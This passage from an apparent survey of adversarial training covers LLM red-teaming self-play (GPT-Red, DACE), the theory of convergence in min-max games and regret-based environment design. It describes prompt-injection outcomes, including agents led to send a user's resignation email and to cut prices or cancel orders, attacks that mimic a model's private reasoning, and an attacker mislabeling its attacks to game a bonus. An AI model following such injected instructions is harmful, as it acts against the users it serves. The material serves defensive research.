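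Training the defender as well as the attacker does not always keep the attacks varied. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) trained separate attackers and defenders. To discourage blanket refusal, they scored the defender's answers to benign requests for relevance and detail, which also rewards quality. Paulus and colleagues had found GRPO unstable in this setting, but Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues made it work, partly by training the attacker alone first so that the defender would not dominate. The variety of attacks still shrank during training, and two recent techniques for preventing this did not solve the problem.

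*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure, in which the defender forgets how to resist old attacks as the attacker moves on to new ones. Its method, a successor to MAGIC, sorts attacks into 120 types, one for each combination of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack. The attacker gets a bonus for using types that are rare in an archive of earlier successes. The defender trains on a mixture of new and archived attacks, with priority for archived ones that still seem to work or that it has not faced for a while.

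Because of the bonus, this game is not zero-sum either. An unsuccessful attack of a rare type can receive up to half the bonus of a successful one, so the attacker may produce some attacks that do the defender no harm. The attacker also labels its own attacks, so it has an incentive to label a familiar trick as a rare one. Yu and colleagues limit mislabeling through the attacker's initial training and check the labels afterwards. They report that the attacks were more varied and that the defender was better at resisting unfamiliar ones.

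Defending against multi-turn attacks may require a separate game. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) used self-play against "mosaic" attacks, in which the attacker spreads a harmful request over a series of prompts. Its Qwen defender reduced attack success by 68.3% and 52.6% on two benchmarks outside its training data. The paper also reports refusals of benign prompts, since attack success could fall simply because the model refuses more.

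### GPT-Red: self-play against many defenders

OpenAI has applied the approach at a much larger scale, mainly against prompt injection. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material a model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. A direct one is a message meant to override higher-priority instructions, such as those from the company running the application. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to write both kinds. They started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model.

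The researchers turned existing training tasks for AI agents into rounds of the game:

1. Choose a task, a defender and an aim for the attacker, such as making the agent reveal private data.
2. Let the attacker edit one piece of untrusted material, for instance the text of an email.
3. Let it test drafts on the defender, read the results and revise the attack before submitting a final version.
4. Reject the attack with a reward of zero if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider could not reach.
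5. Run the defender on the altered task, check whether the attack succeeded and whether the defender finished its original work, and update both models.

Checking that the agent completed its original task prevents it from stopping whenever it sees something suspicious, which is the equivalent of a model refusing every request. Such an agent is safe from injections but useless. In GPT-Red's training, it would deny the attacker a reward but also miss its own reward for completing the task. The payoffs are therefore "typically asymmetric", as Wallace and colleagues put it, and the game is not strictly zero-sum. In many of the direct injection tasks, a program checks whether the defender followed its instructions, and the rewards are often symmetric.

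In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues then trained it against a varied population of defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack. No single attack worked on all of them, so the attacker had to probe each defender for its weakness. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others. GRAD, the robot training method described earlier, similarly uses a collection of opponents, but it also computes an equilibrium among them.

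Both sides started as strong reasoning models, and the attacker kept practising ordinary tasks so that it would not lose its general skills. The researchers also tested attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders, which suggests that the two sides were making progress rather than cycling through the same strategies. In smaller controlled runs, defenders trained in self-play improved faster and became more robust than those trained against a frozen attacker.

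OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement accompanying the paper, compares the finished attacker with human red-teamers, who look for weaknesses in a system for its developer. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios unlike those in its training, and the humans did in 13%. Part of this gap comes from being able to test draft attacks on the defender. GPT-5.5, which was not specially trained to attack, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could test attacks first. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries.

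GPT-Red also succeeded against a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

### From GPT-Red to deployed models

The production model GPT-5.6 benefited from GPT-Red's attacks but was not a player in its self-play. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red, then had it generate attacks to include in GPT-5.6's training. This resembles the "fixed attacks" condition in Self-RedTeam's experiments, except that the attacks come from a far stronger source. An equilibrium between GPT-Red and its training opponents would therefore not guarantee anything about GPT-5.6. Training the two models separately also keeps the attacker's skills out of the released model.

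OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails, on average, on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, or one in 2,000. If attempts were independent, an attacker with GPT-Red's abilities would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 1,400 attempts. GPT-Red had finished training before it faced GPT-5.6, so the figure does not cover an attacker that has learned from GPT-5.6's weaknesses.

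Other tests gave higher failure rates. GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded in just under 4% of attempts. For a harder test, Wallace and colleagues sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked on another model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept whole datasets and all of agentic coding out of training to use as tests. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on these harder tests. These results are good evidence of generalisation, because GPT-5.6 had not been trained on those classes of attack, but they also show how much the failure rate depends on which attacks the tester selects.

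In one class of direct attack, the attacker writes text that resembles the defender's private reasoning, and the defender mistakes it for its own. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Several things changed between the two models, so GPT-Red may not account for all of the improvement. OpenAI says its checks found no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals, but the announcement gives no figures for either. GPT-Red was trained less on images, multi-turn conversations and requests for forbidden content, so its attacks prepare a defender less well for those.

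OpenAI had put an earlier version of the method into a product by the end of 2025. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the agent in OpenAI's Atlas web browser. One attack was an email that led the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It also kept safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring and requests for confirmation, because it considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

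Other laboratories have published related work, mostly on a smaller scale. Meta's AdvGame defended models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Microsoft's experiments defended one with 7 billion. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of the more common practice for production models, which is to reward a model for resisting attacks from sources such as human testers, prompted language models and real use. Because these sources supply a limited set of attacks, a model can learn those particular attacks and remain vulnerable to an attacker that adapts.

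## Making the two-player training converge

An equilibrium policy has a worst-case guarantee, but training has to reach the equilibrium first. The obvious procedure is for each player to repeatedly take small steps that improve its own payoff. This can fail even in a very simple game, although the same approach usually works for a single learner minimising a loss.

### Spirals in the game xy

Suppose the policy chooses a number x, the adversary chooses a number y, and the policy's loss is xy. At x = y = 0 neither player can gain by changing only its own number, so this is the equilibrium. The earlier example with two policies and two tasks has the same form. If x is the probability of playing A minus 1/3, and y is the share of task 2 minus 1/2, the policy's expected reward is 0.6 − 1.2xy.

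Suppose both players take a gradient step of size η at the same time:

x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx

When the two new values are squared and added, the cross terms cancel, so each step multiplies x² + y², the squared distance from equilibrium, by 1 + η². At η = 0.1, the players circle the equilibrium roughly once every 63 steps, and their distance from it grows by a factor of about 1.64 every 100 steps. A smaller η slows this growth but can't stop it, because 1 + η² is greater than 1 for any positive η.

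Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, used this game to explain why generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones, are hard to train. They also analysed alternating updates, in which the adversary responds to the policy's new x instead of its old one. The quantity x² + y² − ηxy then stays exactly constant, so the players stay on an ellipse around the equilibrium and never converge to it. RARL, the robot training method described earlier, also alternates, although each player's turn lasts for many updates.

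The extragradient method, which Galina Korpelevich published in 1976, makes the players converge. Each player takes a trial step, measures the gradient at the trial point, returns to where it started, and takes the real step with that gradient:

x ← x − η(y + ηx) and y ← y + η(x − ηy)

Compared with the plain update, this one adds −η²x to x and −η²y to y, and both terms pull towards zero. Each step now multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴. At η = 0.1, the distance shrinks to about 0.61 of its original size in 100 steps.

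### What cycling looks like in training curves

In the game xy, the loss rises and falls twice each time the players circle the equilibrium, and it averages out near zero. In the two-task example, a smoothed reward curve would therefore stay near 0.6, the value of the game, and training would seem to have converged even as the policy swung between too much A and too much B. Swings of constant size suggest that the players are circling the equilibrium, and growing swings suggest that they are spiraling away from it.

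The policy's reward against its current adversary is hard to interpret. A high reward may only mean that the adversary is weak, and a low one may mean that the adversary is strong or that the policy is weak (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020, *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*). A better check is to save copies of both players during training and play them against each other, as Wallace and colleagues did with GPT-Red. If the players are cycling, a late policy does well against recent adversaries but badly against some early ones.

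### Convergence on average

The classical remedy is to keep every policy from the run and use a random mixture of them. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire analysed this approach in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). The guarantee for proxy-boosting in an earlier section follows from their analysis.

Suppose there are n tasks and rewards lie between 0 and 1. In round t, the policy trains until it is a best response π_t to the adversary's current weights q_t. The adversary then updates its weights by the multiplicative rule of group DRO, with −J(π_t, i) as the loss on task i. Let W be the sum over tasks of exp(−η × total reward so far on that task), and let v be the value of the game. The proof has four steps:

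1. W starts at n. Round t multiplies it by the average of exp(−ηJ(π_t, i)) under q_t. By a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1, this average is at most exp(−ηJ(π_t, q_t) + η²/8).
2. After T rounds, W is at least as large as its largest term, exp(−ηM), where M is the total reward on the task where the policies did worst.
3. Combining these two facts and taking logarithms shows that the average of J(π_t, q_t) over the run is at most M/T + (log n)/(ηT) + η/8.
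4. Each π_t is a best response, so J(π_t, q_t) is at least v. With η = √(8 log n / T), it follows that M/T ≥ v − √(log n / (2T)).

M/T is the worst-case expected reward of a player that picks one of the T policies at random. This player, the average iterate, is therefore within √(log n / (2T)) of the best possible worst case, and the adversary's average weights are equally close to optimal. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds. With 100 tasks, getting within 0.05 takes about 920 rounds, and with 10,000 tasks about 1,840.

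In the two-task example, the average policy reaches the equilibrium, but the last iterate, the policy that training ends with, does not. Each time the policy plays A, the log-odds of task 1 fall by 0.8η, and each time it plays B, they rise by 0.4η. If the weights start equal and the policy breaks ties in favour of A, it repeats the cycle A, B, B. Over any number of complete cycles, A's share is exactly one third, which is the equilibrium. But the policy in any single round is A or B, with a worst case of 0.2 or 0.4 instead of 0.6, however long training continues.

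Updating both players gradually doesn't solve the problem. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies players that choose whatever strategy has the highest total past payoff minus a penalty. Depending on the penalty, this rule gives multiplicative weights or a form of gradient ascent. The paper analyses a continuous-time version, which removes the outward drift that finite steps cause. If the game has an equilibrium that gives every option some probability, almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

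With multiplicative weights, the sum over both players of the KL divergence from the player's current strategy to its equilibrium strategy never changes, so players that start away from equilibrium can never approach it. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that players of this kind can settle only if the game has a unique equilibrium and it involves no randomisation. Their online regret still shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so low online regret is not evidence that the players have stopped moving.

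### Why averages are awkward for neural networks

A mixture of policies is easy to store when each policy is a short list of probabilities, but when each is a neural network, the designer has to keep hundreds of networks and load one at random for each use. Averaging their parameters into a single network takes much less storage, but it produces a different policy. Suppose one network steers left around a tree and another steers right. A mixture of the two always avoids the tree, while the averaged network may drive straight into it.

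Averaging parameters can work in the game xy because the payoff is linear in each player's number. Gidel and colleagues show that the average converges to the equilibrium under alternating updates, whose iterates stay bounded, but diverges under simultaneous updates. A moving average over recent parameters, like AdvGame's, can still help neural networks because recent networks are similar to one another, but it does not mix policies from different parts of a long cycle.

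Another option is to train one more network to imitate the mixture. Neural fictitious self-play, which Johannes Heinrich and David Silver introduced in 2016, does this with a stored sample of each player's past behaviour. *Pipeline PSRO* (2020) notes that this sample may have to be very large in complex games.

### Pools and populations of opponents

Many systems keep a collection of old opponents, so the policy doesn't forget how to handle them, and then deploy the latest policy. GRAD, the method for linked disturbances, follows a general scheme of this kind called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). *Pipeline PSRO* speeds up PSRO by training several best responses at once.

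Vinitsky and colleagues used a simpler method, starting several adversaries from different random parameters and drawing one at random for each attempt at the task. Each adversary trained only on the attempts it took part in. Their motivating example is a robot that has to walk east in a wind from the north or south. A single adversary usually produces a predictable wind in each situation, so the robot learns to lean against it and may fall when the wind stops or turns. With several adversaries, if the robot leans one way, another adversary can push it from the other side.

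The researchers first trained policies against one adversary each and then swapped the adversaries between runs. Each policy did well against its own adversary and very badly against the others, although all the adversaries had the same powers. Policies trained against three adversaries kept their performance after the swap. The next table gives the average reward over ten runs on eight held-out combinations of friction settings, with no adversary present.

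| Robot | No adversary | Domain randomisation | One adversary | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 1636 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 |
| Half-cheetah | 5592 | 3656 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 |
| Ant | 2908 | 3613 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 |

The population of adversaries helped the hopper a great deal and the half-cheetah somewhat, but made almost no difference to the ant. Domain randomisation over mass and friction did best on two robots, but on the half-cheetah it did worse than ordinary training because the policy specialised in low friction at the expense of other conditions. When the researchers tried up to 11 adversaries on the hopper, the test reward peaked at three. They kept total experience fixed, so each adversary in a larger population got less practice, which may explain the peak.

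Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no compelling theoretical explanation for why a population of adversaries helps. The population might approximate a mixed equilibrium, or it might just make it more likely that at least one adversary is strong. They also found less benefit from a single adversary than Pinto and colleagues had, and suggest that the difference may be due to where Pinto and colleagues chose to apply the forces.

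### Looking ahead to stabilise the last iterate

A designer who wants to deploy one network needs the last iterate to converge. The extragradient method achieves this in the game xy, at the cost of two gradient calculations per update. Optimistic updates need only one, because they use the previous gradient to predict the next. Write z for both players' parameters and F(z) for the direction each player moves away from. The update is

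z_{t+1} = z_t − 2ηF(z_t) + ηF(z_{t−1})

This rule predicts the next gradient by adding the most recent change in the gradient to its current value. In the game xy at η = 0.1, the distance after 100 steps is again about 0.61 of the original, but the rule needs half as many gradient calculations as the extragradient method.

*Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) lists both methods among those with proven last-iterate convergence in zero-sum games. An optimistic form of multiplicative weights also converges under certain conditions. However, *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (2025) cites lower bounds showing that, in the worst case, the last iterate of the extragradient and optimistic gradient methods approaches equilibrium no faster than 1/√T. Averages of optimistic play can achieve roughly 1/T, so a single final policy is more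 convenient but can converge more slowly.

These results assume payoffs like those in von Neumann's theorem, and most also assume exact gradients. In reinforcement learning, each player estimates its gradient from a limited number of attempts, so the estimates are noisy, and extrapolating from them amplifies the noise.

### Pulling both players towards a reference policy

A different way to stop the spiral is to penalise each player for moving far from a fixed reference. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, analyse an algorithm of this kind called magnetic mirror descent. Both players choose their next policy by solving

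π_{t+1} = argmax over π of { E_π[q_t] − α KL(π‖ρ) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t) }

Here q_t gives the expected payoff of each action against the opponent's current policy. The second term pulls the player towards the reference policy ρ, which the researchers call the magnet, and the third limits the size of each step. For a finite list of actions, the solution is

π_{t+1} ∝ [ π_t × ρ^(αη) × exp(ηq_t) ]^(1/(1 + αη))

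With α = 0, this is the multiplicative weights update, which cycles. Sokota and colleagues prove that the last iterate converges exponentially fast when α > 0 and η ≤ α/L², where L measures how strongly a change in one player's strategy can affect the other's payoffs. Each step then multiplies the divergence from the solution by at most 1/(1 + ηα).

However, the solution is an equilibrium of the penalised game, which differs from the Nash equilibrium of the original game. In the game xy with quadratic penalties, L is 1. If the references are a distance of 1 from the true equilibrium and α = 0.1, the players end up about 0.1 away from it. Reducing α to 0.01 reduces the error to about 0.01 but slows convergence. At the best step size, η = α, the squared distance to the penalised equilibrium halves every 70 steps when α = 0.1 and every 6,900 steps when α = 0.01. To get closer to the true equilibrium,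 a designer can reduce α gradually or periodically reset the reference to the current policy.

Language model training often has this structure. The usual KL penalty for moving away from the initial model is the second term in the formula, and methods such as PPO limit the size of each update, much as the third term does. The convergence theorem covers only small games in which the players can adjust each probability directly, but it suggests that penalties on both the attacker and the defender should stabilize their training.

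Experiments in small games support this approach. Sokota and colleagues found that magnetic mirror descent was competitive with counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard algorithm for solving poker. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) compared neural network methods on hidden-information versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex. Generic policy gradient methods such as PPO reached the lowest exploitability overall, though neural fictitious self-play matched them in a few cases. PSRO did poorly except in one game, where some runs found an exact equilibrium. These results suggest that training against a pool of opponents does not remove the need for a stable learning rule, at least in games of this size.

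### When one player is too strong

Training can also fail because one player overwhelms the other. Kaiqing Zhang, Bin Hu and Tamer Başar showed this in 2020 for linear-quadratic control, in which the system responds linearly to every input and the cost is quadratic. Engineers can solve such problems exactly, yet RARL could learn a policy that made the system unstable if the initial policy was not robust enough to withstand the adversary. They also gave a provably convergent method that starts from a robust policy and fully re-optimises the adversary before each policy update.

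*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2024) starts with a weak adversary. Its method, QARL, rewards the adversary for acting randomly, with a weight called the temperature. At a high temperature the adversary acts almost randomly, so the policy faces a nearly ordinary learning problem. QARL then gradually lowers the temperature towards zero. After each round, it picks new temperatures as close to zero as possible while keeping the policy's expected reward above a threshold and avoiding abrupt changes in temperature.

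They tested the methods on 15 simulated control tasks. The table shows changes relative to soft actor-critic, the same kind of learning algorithm without an adversary. For the first measure, they froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it. For the second, they varied properties such as mass and friction, with no adversary.

| Method | Reward against a new adversary | Reward under changed conditions |
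|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Gradual increase in the adversary's maximum force | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

RARL's policies did worse against a new adversary than policies trained without one. On a pole-balancing task with rare rewards, RARL averaged 47, compared with 188 for training without an adversary and 203 for QARL. RARL's adversary probably kept the policy from finding any reward to learn from. The method in the second row used the same automatic schedule as QARL but limited the adversary's force instead of its skill. Its poor results suggest that the randomness in QARL's adversary helped, and that a gradual start alone was not enough.

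PAIRED, the method with a task designer and two players, can get stuck in a related way. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a run in a car-racing simulator in which the protagonist struggled on the early tracks and never recovered. The antagonist kept doing well on ever simpler tracks, so the designer could earn a high regret score without making the tracks more complex. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still could not drive a simple round track.

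Mediratta and colleagues had the protagonist imitate the antagonist, which by construction could already solve the tasks. They also found that the designer often ended up producing only a narrow set of mazes. It has to set more than 169 parameters before it gets any reward, so it tends to stick with what has worked. Rewarding the players for randomness reduced this problem. With such changes, PAIRED did about as well as ACCEL in mazes and better than robust PLR in car racing. In language models, Self-RedTeam addresses similar imbalances by keeping separate reward averages for attacker and defender, and GPT-Red does so by using a varied set of defenders.

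### Two learning rates and a convergence theorem

If the adversary learns much faster than the policy, it stays close to a best response, so the policy trains on something close to its true worst-case loss and can minimise it like any other function. This works only if the best response changes smoothly. In the game xy, it jumps from one extreme to the other when x changes sign. Subtracting αy²/2 from the adversary's payoff makes the best response y = x/α, and the policy's worst-case loss becomes x²/(2α), which gradient descent minimises easily. With small simultaneous steps, the players converge whenever the policy's learning rate is below α.

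Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, apply this idea to environment design. In PAIRED the designer is a neural network, and its payoff is not concave in its parameters. They replace it with an explicit list of probabilities y, one for each task:

min over x of max over y of { Σ y_i s_i(x) + αH(y) }

Here x denotes the policy's parameters, s_i(x) is its regret or negative reward on task i, and H is entropy, which is largest when all tasks are equally likely. The sum is linear in y, so adding the entropy term makes the objective strongly concave in y, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The objective need not be convex in x, so the policy can still be a neural network.

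Their theorem says that training finds a policy at which the gradient of the worst-case objective is smaller than ε. The number of iterations is of the order of

ℓ³/(α²ε²) + ℓ³/(αε⁴)

where ℓ measures how quickly the gradients can change. For a small target ε, halving it takes about 16 times as many iterations. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The set of tasks is finite and fixed, attempts have a limited length, and rewards are bounded.
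- The policy changes smoothly with its parameters and gives every action at least a minimum probability.
- The adversary gives every task at least a minimum probability ξ.
- The adversary's score is regret or negative reward, so the game is zero-sum.
- The policy's learning rate is of the order of α²/ℓ³, and the adversary's is of the order of 1/ℓ.

The result applies to the best iterate, meaning that some policy visited during training meets the condition. That policy may not be the last one, and finding it would require estimating the worst-case gradient for every saved policy. A small gradient also means only that slight changes to the parameters would not help much, so the policy's worst-case performance may still be far from the best achievable.

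The learning rates in the theorem are too far apart for practical use. Their ratio is ℓ²/α². With n tasks, ℓ is at least α/ξ and ξ is at most 1/n, so the ratio is at least n², ignoring constants. For the 4,000 tasks in the experiments, n² is 16 million, but the researchers used ratios between 5 and 100. They also updated the policy with PPO instead of plain gradient steps, and usually replaced low-scoring tasks with new ones during training.

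The researchers compared this practical version, called NCC, with PLR, domain randomisation and Sampling for Learnability in three environments, with ten runs per method. In small mazes, where they could calculate regret exactly, NCC did much better than every other method on the hardest solvable mazes when it scored tasks by regret. In XLand-Minigrid, a collection of grid worlds with varying rules, NCC had a much higher success rate than the alternatives, but only when it scored tasks by learnability. In Craftax, a more complex survival game, it performed about as well as a generalised form of Sampling for Learnability.

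Only the maze result comes from a zero-sum score. Scoring by learnability makes the game non-zero-sum, and in XLand-Minigrid the researchers also set α to zero, which removes the strong concavity. The theorem therefore does not apply to the environment with the largest improvement. It still offers practical guidance, since an adversary that only sets weights on a list, as in group DRO for language models, is much easier to train against than one that is itself a neural network, such as an attacker model that writes prompts.

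### How hard the general problem is

Complexity theory explains why this structure matters. A single learner can find an approximate stationary point, where its gradient is no larger than ε, in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². Each step lowers the loss, so the learner can't return to where it was. With two players, no such quantity falls at every step. If the payoff is concave for the adversary, as in Monette and colleagues' game, finding a local solution still takes only a polynomial number of steps. The results below are for payoffs that are neither convex for the policy nor concave for the adversary, as when both players are neural networks.

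*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proved that it is PPAD-complete to find an approximate local solution, meaning one where neither player can gain more than a small amount by a small move. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. The best-known example is computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game. The proof relied on joint constraints, where one player's choice limits the other's options. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) found that the problem is hard even for bilinear payoffs, such as xy, when the two players face different constraints of this kind. In most adversarial training, however, each player's options don't depend on the other's choice.

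Several results in 2026 settled the independent case. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved that the problem remains PPAD-hard, so no algorithm solves it in polynomial time unless PPAD equals P. The usual proof technique makes one player imitate the other, which fails in a zero-sum game because the other player then gains by moving away. They avoided this obstacle by building games in which any solution that breaks the intended pattern yields a solution to a different hard problem.

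*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) removed the condition about PPAD for algorithms that learn about the payoff only by measuring its value and gradient at chosen points, as all gradient-based training does. In the worst case, such an algorithm needs a number of measurements exponential in 1/ε or in the number of parameters, however much it computes between them. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) showed that the problem is PPAD-hard even for quadratic payoffs in which each variable appears in at most three terms. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) extended a weaker form of hardness to problems with only two dimensions.

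These theorems concern the hardest payoffs in each class, and the games that arise in training may be easier. But the theorems do imply that no optimiser can guarantee efficient convergence for every pair of neural networks, so a designer has to rely on special structure or on tests of the particular run. Even a run that converges may converge to one of several equilibria, which the next section discusses.

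### Symptoms, causes and remedies

The table lists common problems in two-player training. Several of them can produce the same reward curve, so it helps to play saved copies of both players against each other before choosing a remedy.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards swing regularly, and late policies lose to early adversaries | Cycling | Extragradient or optimistic updates, a penalty towards a reference policy, a pool of old opponents |
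| The swings grow until training breaks down | Outward spiral from large simultaneous steps | Smaller steps together with a penalty on both players |
| High reward against the policy's own adversary, low reward against adversaries from other runs | Overfitting to one adversary | Several adversaries with different starting points |
| The policy's reward stays near zero from the start | The adversary is too strong too early, or the tasks are impossible | A more random adversary at first, a robust initial policy, scoring by regret |
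| The adversary keeps choosing the same few tasks | Collapse of the adversary's randomness | An entropy bonus, a minimum probability for each task |
| In PAIRED, the antagonist succeeds on easy tasks and the protagonist does not | The protagonist has fallen behind | Imitation of the antagonist |
| The policy follows every change in the adversary's choices | The policy learns too fast relative to the adversary | A lower learning rate for the policy, a higher one for the adversary |
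| Both players settle, but a new adversary finds large weaknesses | Too strong a pull towards the reference, a poor local solution, or a weak training adversary | A gradual reduction in the penalty, new starting points, a stronger adversary |

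## Which of several equilibria training reaches

Two training runs on the same zero-sum game can converge to different equilibria. The resulting policies have the same worst-case performance, but their performance can differ greatly on tasks that the adversary does not choose.

### What all equilibria of a zero-sum game share

All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, and a policy from one equilibrium also forms an equilibrium with the adversary from any other, a property called interchangeability (see the background section). A random mixture of two equilibrium policies is also an equilibrium policy, because each guarantees at least the game's value.

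The policies can still differ a great deal. Suppose training can produce these three, and the numbers are their rewards:

| Policy | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No policy earns more than 0.5 on task 1, so the adversary can limit any policy to 0.5 by always choosing that task. C, D and E each earn at least 0.5 on every task, so all three are equilibrium policies. Against a weaker adversary that picks task 2 a fifth of the time and task 1 otherwise, C earns 0.58, D earns 0.52 and E earns 0.50. If the three tasks are equally common in use, C and D each average 0.67 and E averages 0.50.

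E is never better than C or D, but nothing in the game moves training away from it. As long as the adversary plays task 1, all three policies earn the same, and training provides no information about the other tasks.

### Regret stagnation

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how this problem arises when the adversary's score is regret. One of its examples is a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a junction with a goal hidden on the left or the right. The two versions of the maze look identical to the policy, which earns 1 for choosing the correct side and −1 for the wrong one. If the policy turns left with probability p, its regret is 2(1 − p) when the goal is on the left and 2p when it is on the right. The larger of the two is smallest at p = 1/2, where both equal 1, so training cannot reduce the worst-case regret any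 further.

The adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0, so regret is at most 0.9. Once the policy tosses a fair coin in the T-mazes, its regret there is higher than in any ordinary maze, even if it fails them all. At equilibrium the adversary therefore samples each T-maze half the time and never samples an ordinary maze. Among policies that toss the coin, one that solves every ordinary maze and one that solves none are equally good by the minimax regret standard. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

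The earlier theorem on goal misgeneralisation gives no useful guarantee here. When the policy cannot tell tasks apart, the theorem's bound grows by the difference in irreducible regret between the adversary's distribution and the deployment distribution. If deployment consists of ordinary mazes, that difference is 1.0, which exceeds the 0.9 at stake.

Monette and colleagues list regret stagnation among the drawbacks of regret and describe learnability, p(1 − p) for a success rate of p, as a prominent alternative. Learnability doesn't solve the T-maze problem, because a policy that tosses a coin succeeds in half its attempts, which gives T-mazes the highest possible learnability, 0.25. Learnability works better when blind guesses rarely succeed. With 64 options and one correct answer, guessing at random gives a learnability of only about 0.015.

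### A chain of refined games

Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter objective, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret (BLP), where "level" means task. It requires the policy to solve a chain of games:

1. Solve the ordinary minimax regret game, and note which tasks the adversary chooses with positive probability.
2. Remove those tasks from the adversary's options. The policy must keep its behaviour in every history it could encounter on them, where a history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. It may change its behaviour in all other histories.
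3. Solve this smaller game, with regret again as the adversary's payoff. Remove the tasks chosen this time as well, and repeat until none are left.

In the example, the first game fixes the policy's behavior in the T-mazes, which is a coin toss. Ordinary mazes look different from T-mazes, so the policy can still learn to solve them in the second game, and its regret there can fall from as much as 0.9 to zero.

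Each new game provably leaves regret on the removed tasks unchanged, because of the rule in step 2. An equilibrium of the new game also cannot have higher worst-case regret on the remaining tasks, because the policy could always keep its old behaviour everywhere. The final policy is therefore still a minimax regret policy for the original game.

Another theorem shows that a BLP policy acts consistently with a perfect Bayesian policy. In every history that can occur, its behaviour is optimal for some belief about which task it faces, and that belief follows Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

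BLP does not always achieve the lowest possible regret on the remaining tasks. If an ordinary maze began with the same view as a T-maze, the policy would still have to choose at random there, however much regret that caused in the ordinary maze.

Requiring minimax regret again after every observation can destroy the overall guarantee. Suppose there are two tasks, and the policy must bet $100 on which one it faces after seeing a signal that is right 99% of the time. Following the signal earns $98 on average, compared with $100 for a policy that knows the task, so the regret is $2 on both tasks. A policy that minimises worst-case regret only after seeing the signal doesn't take the signal's reliability into account. Both tasks are still possible, so it bets at random and has a regret of $100. BLP avoids this because it changes behaviour only in histories that the earlier games could not produce.

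### ReMiDi

ReMiDi, the algorithm for this objective, approximates the chain of games. In the experiments, it first ran robust PLR, the replay method described earlier, for a fixed number of updates. It then started a new buffer that rejected any task on which the policy's whole history matched a history from an earlier buffer. A single network learned all the tasks, and training updated it only on the parts of each attempt that differed from earlier histories.

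In the maze experiment, half of the randomly generated tasks were T-mazes. Robust PLR with exact regret soon trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on held-out ordinary mazes. ReMiDi trained first on T-mazes and then on other tasks, and it solved more of the held-out mazes. In a second experiment, the adversary could blindfold the policy. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on blindfolded tasks. It solved fewer test mazes than ReMiDi but still solved many, so stagnation does not always make a policy useless.

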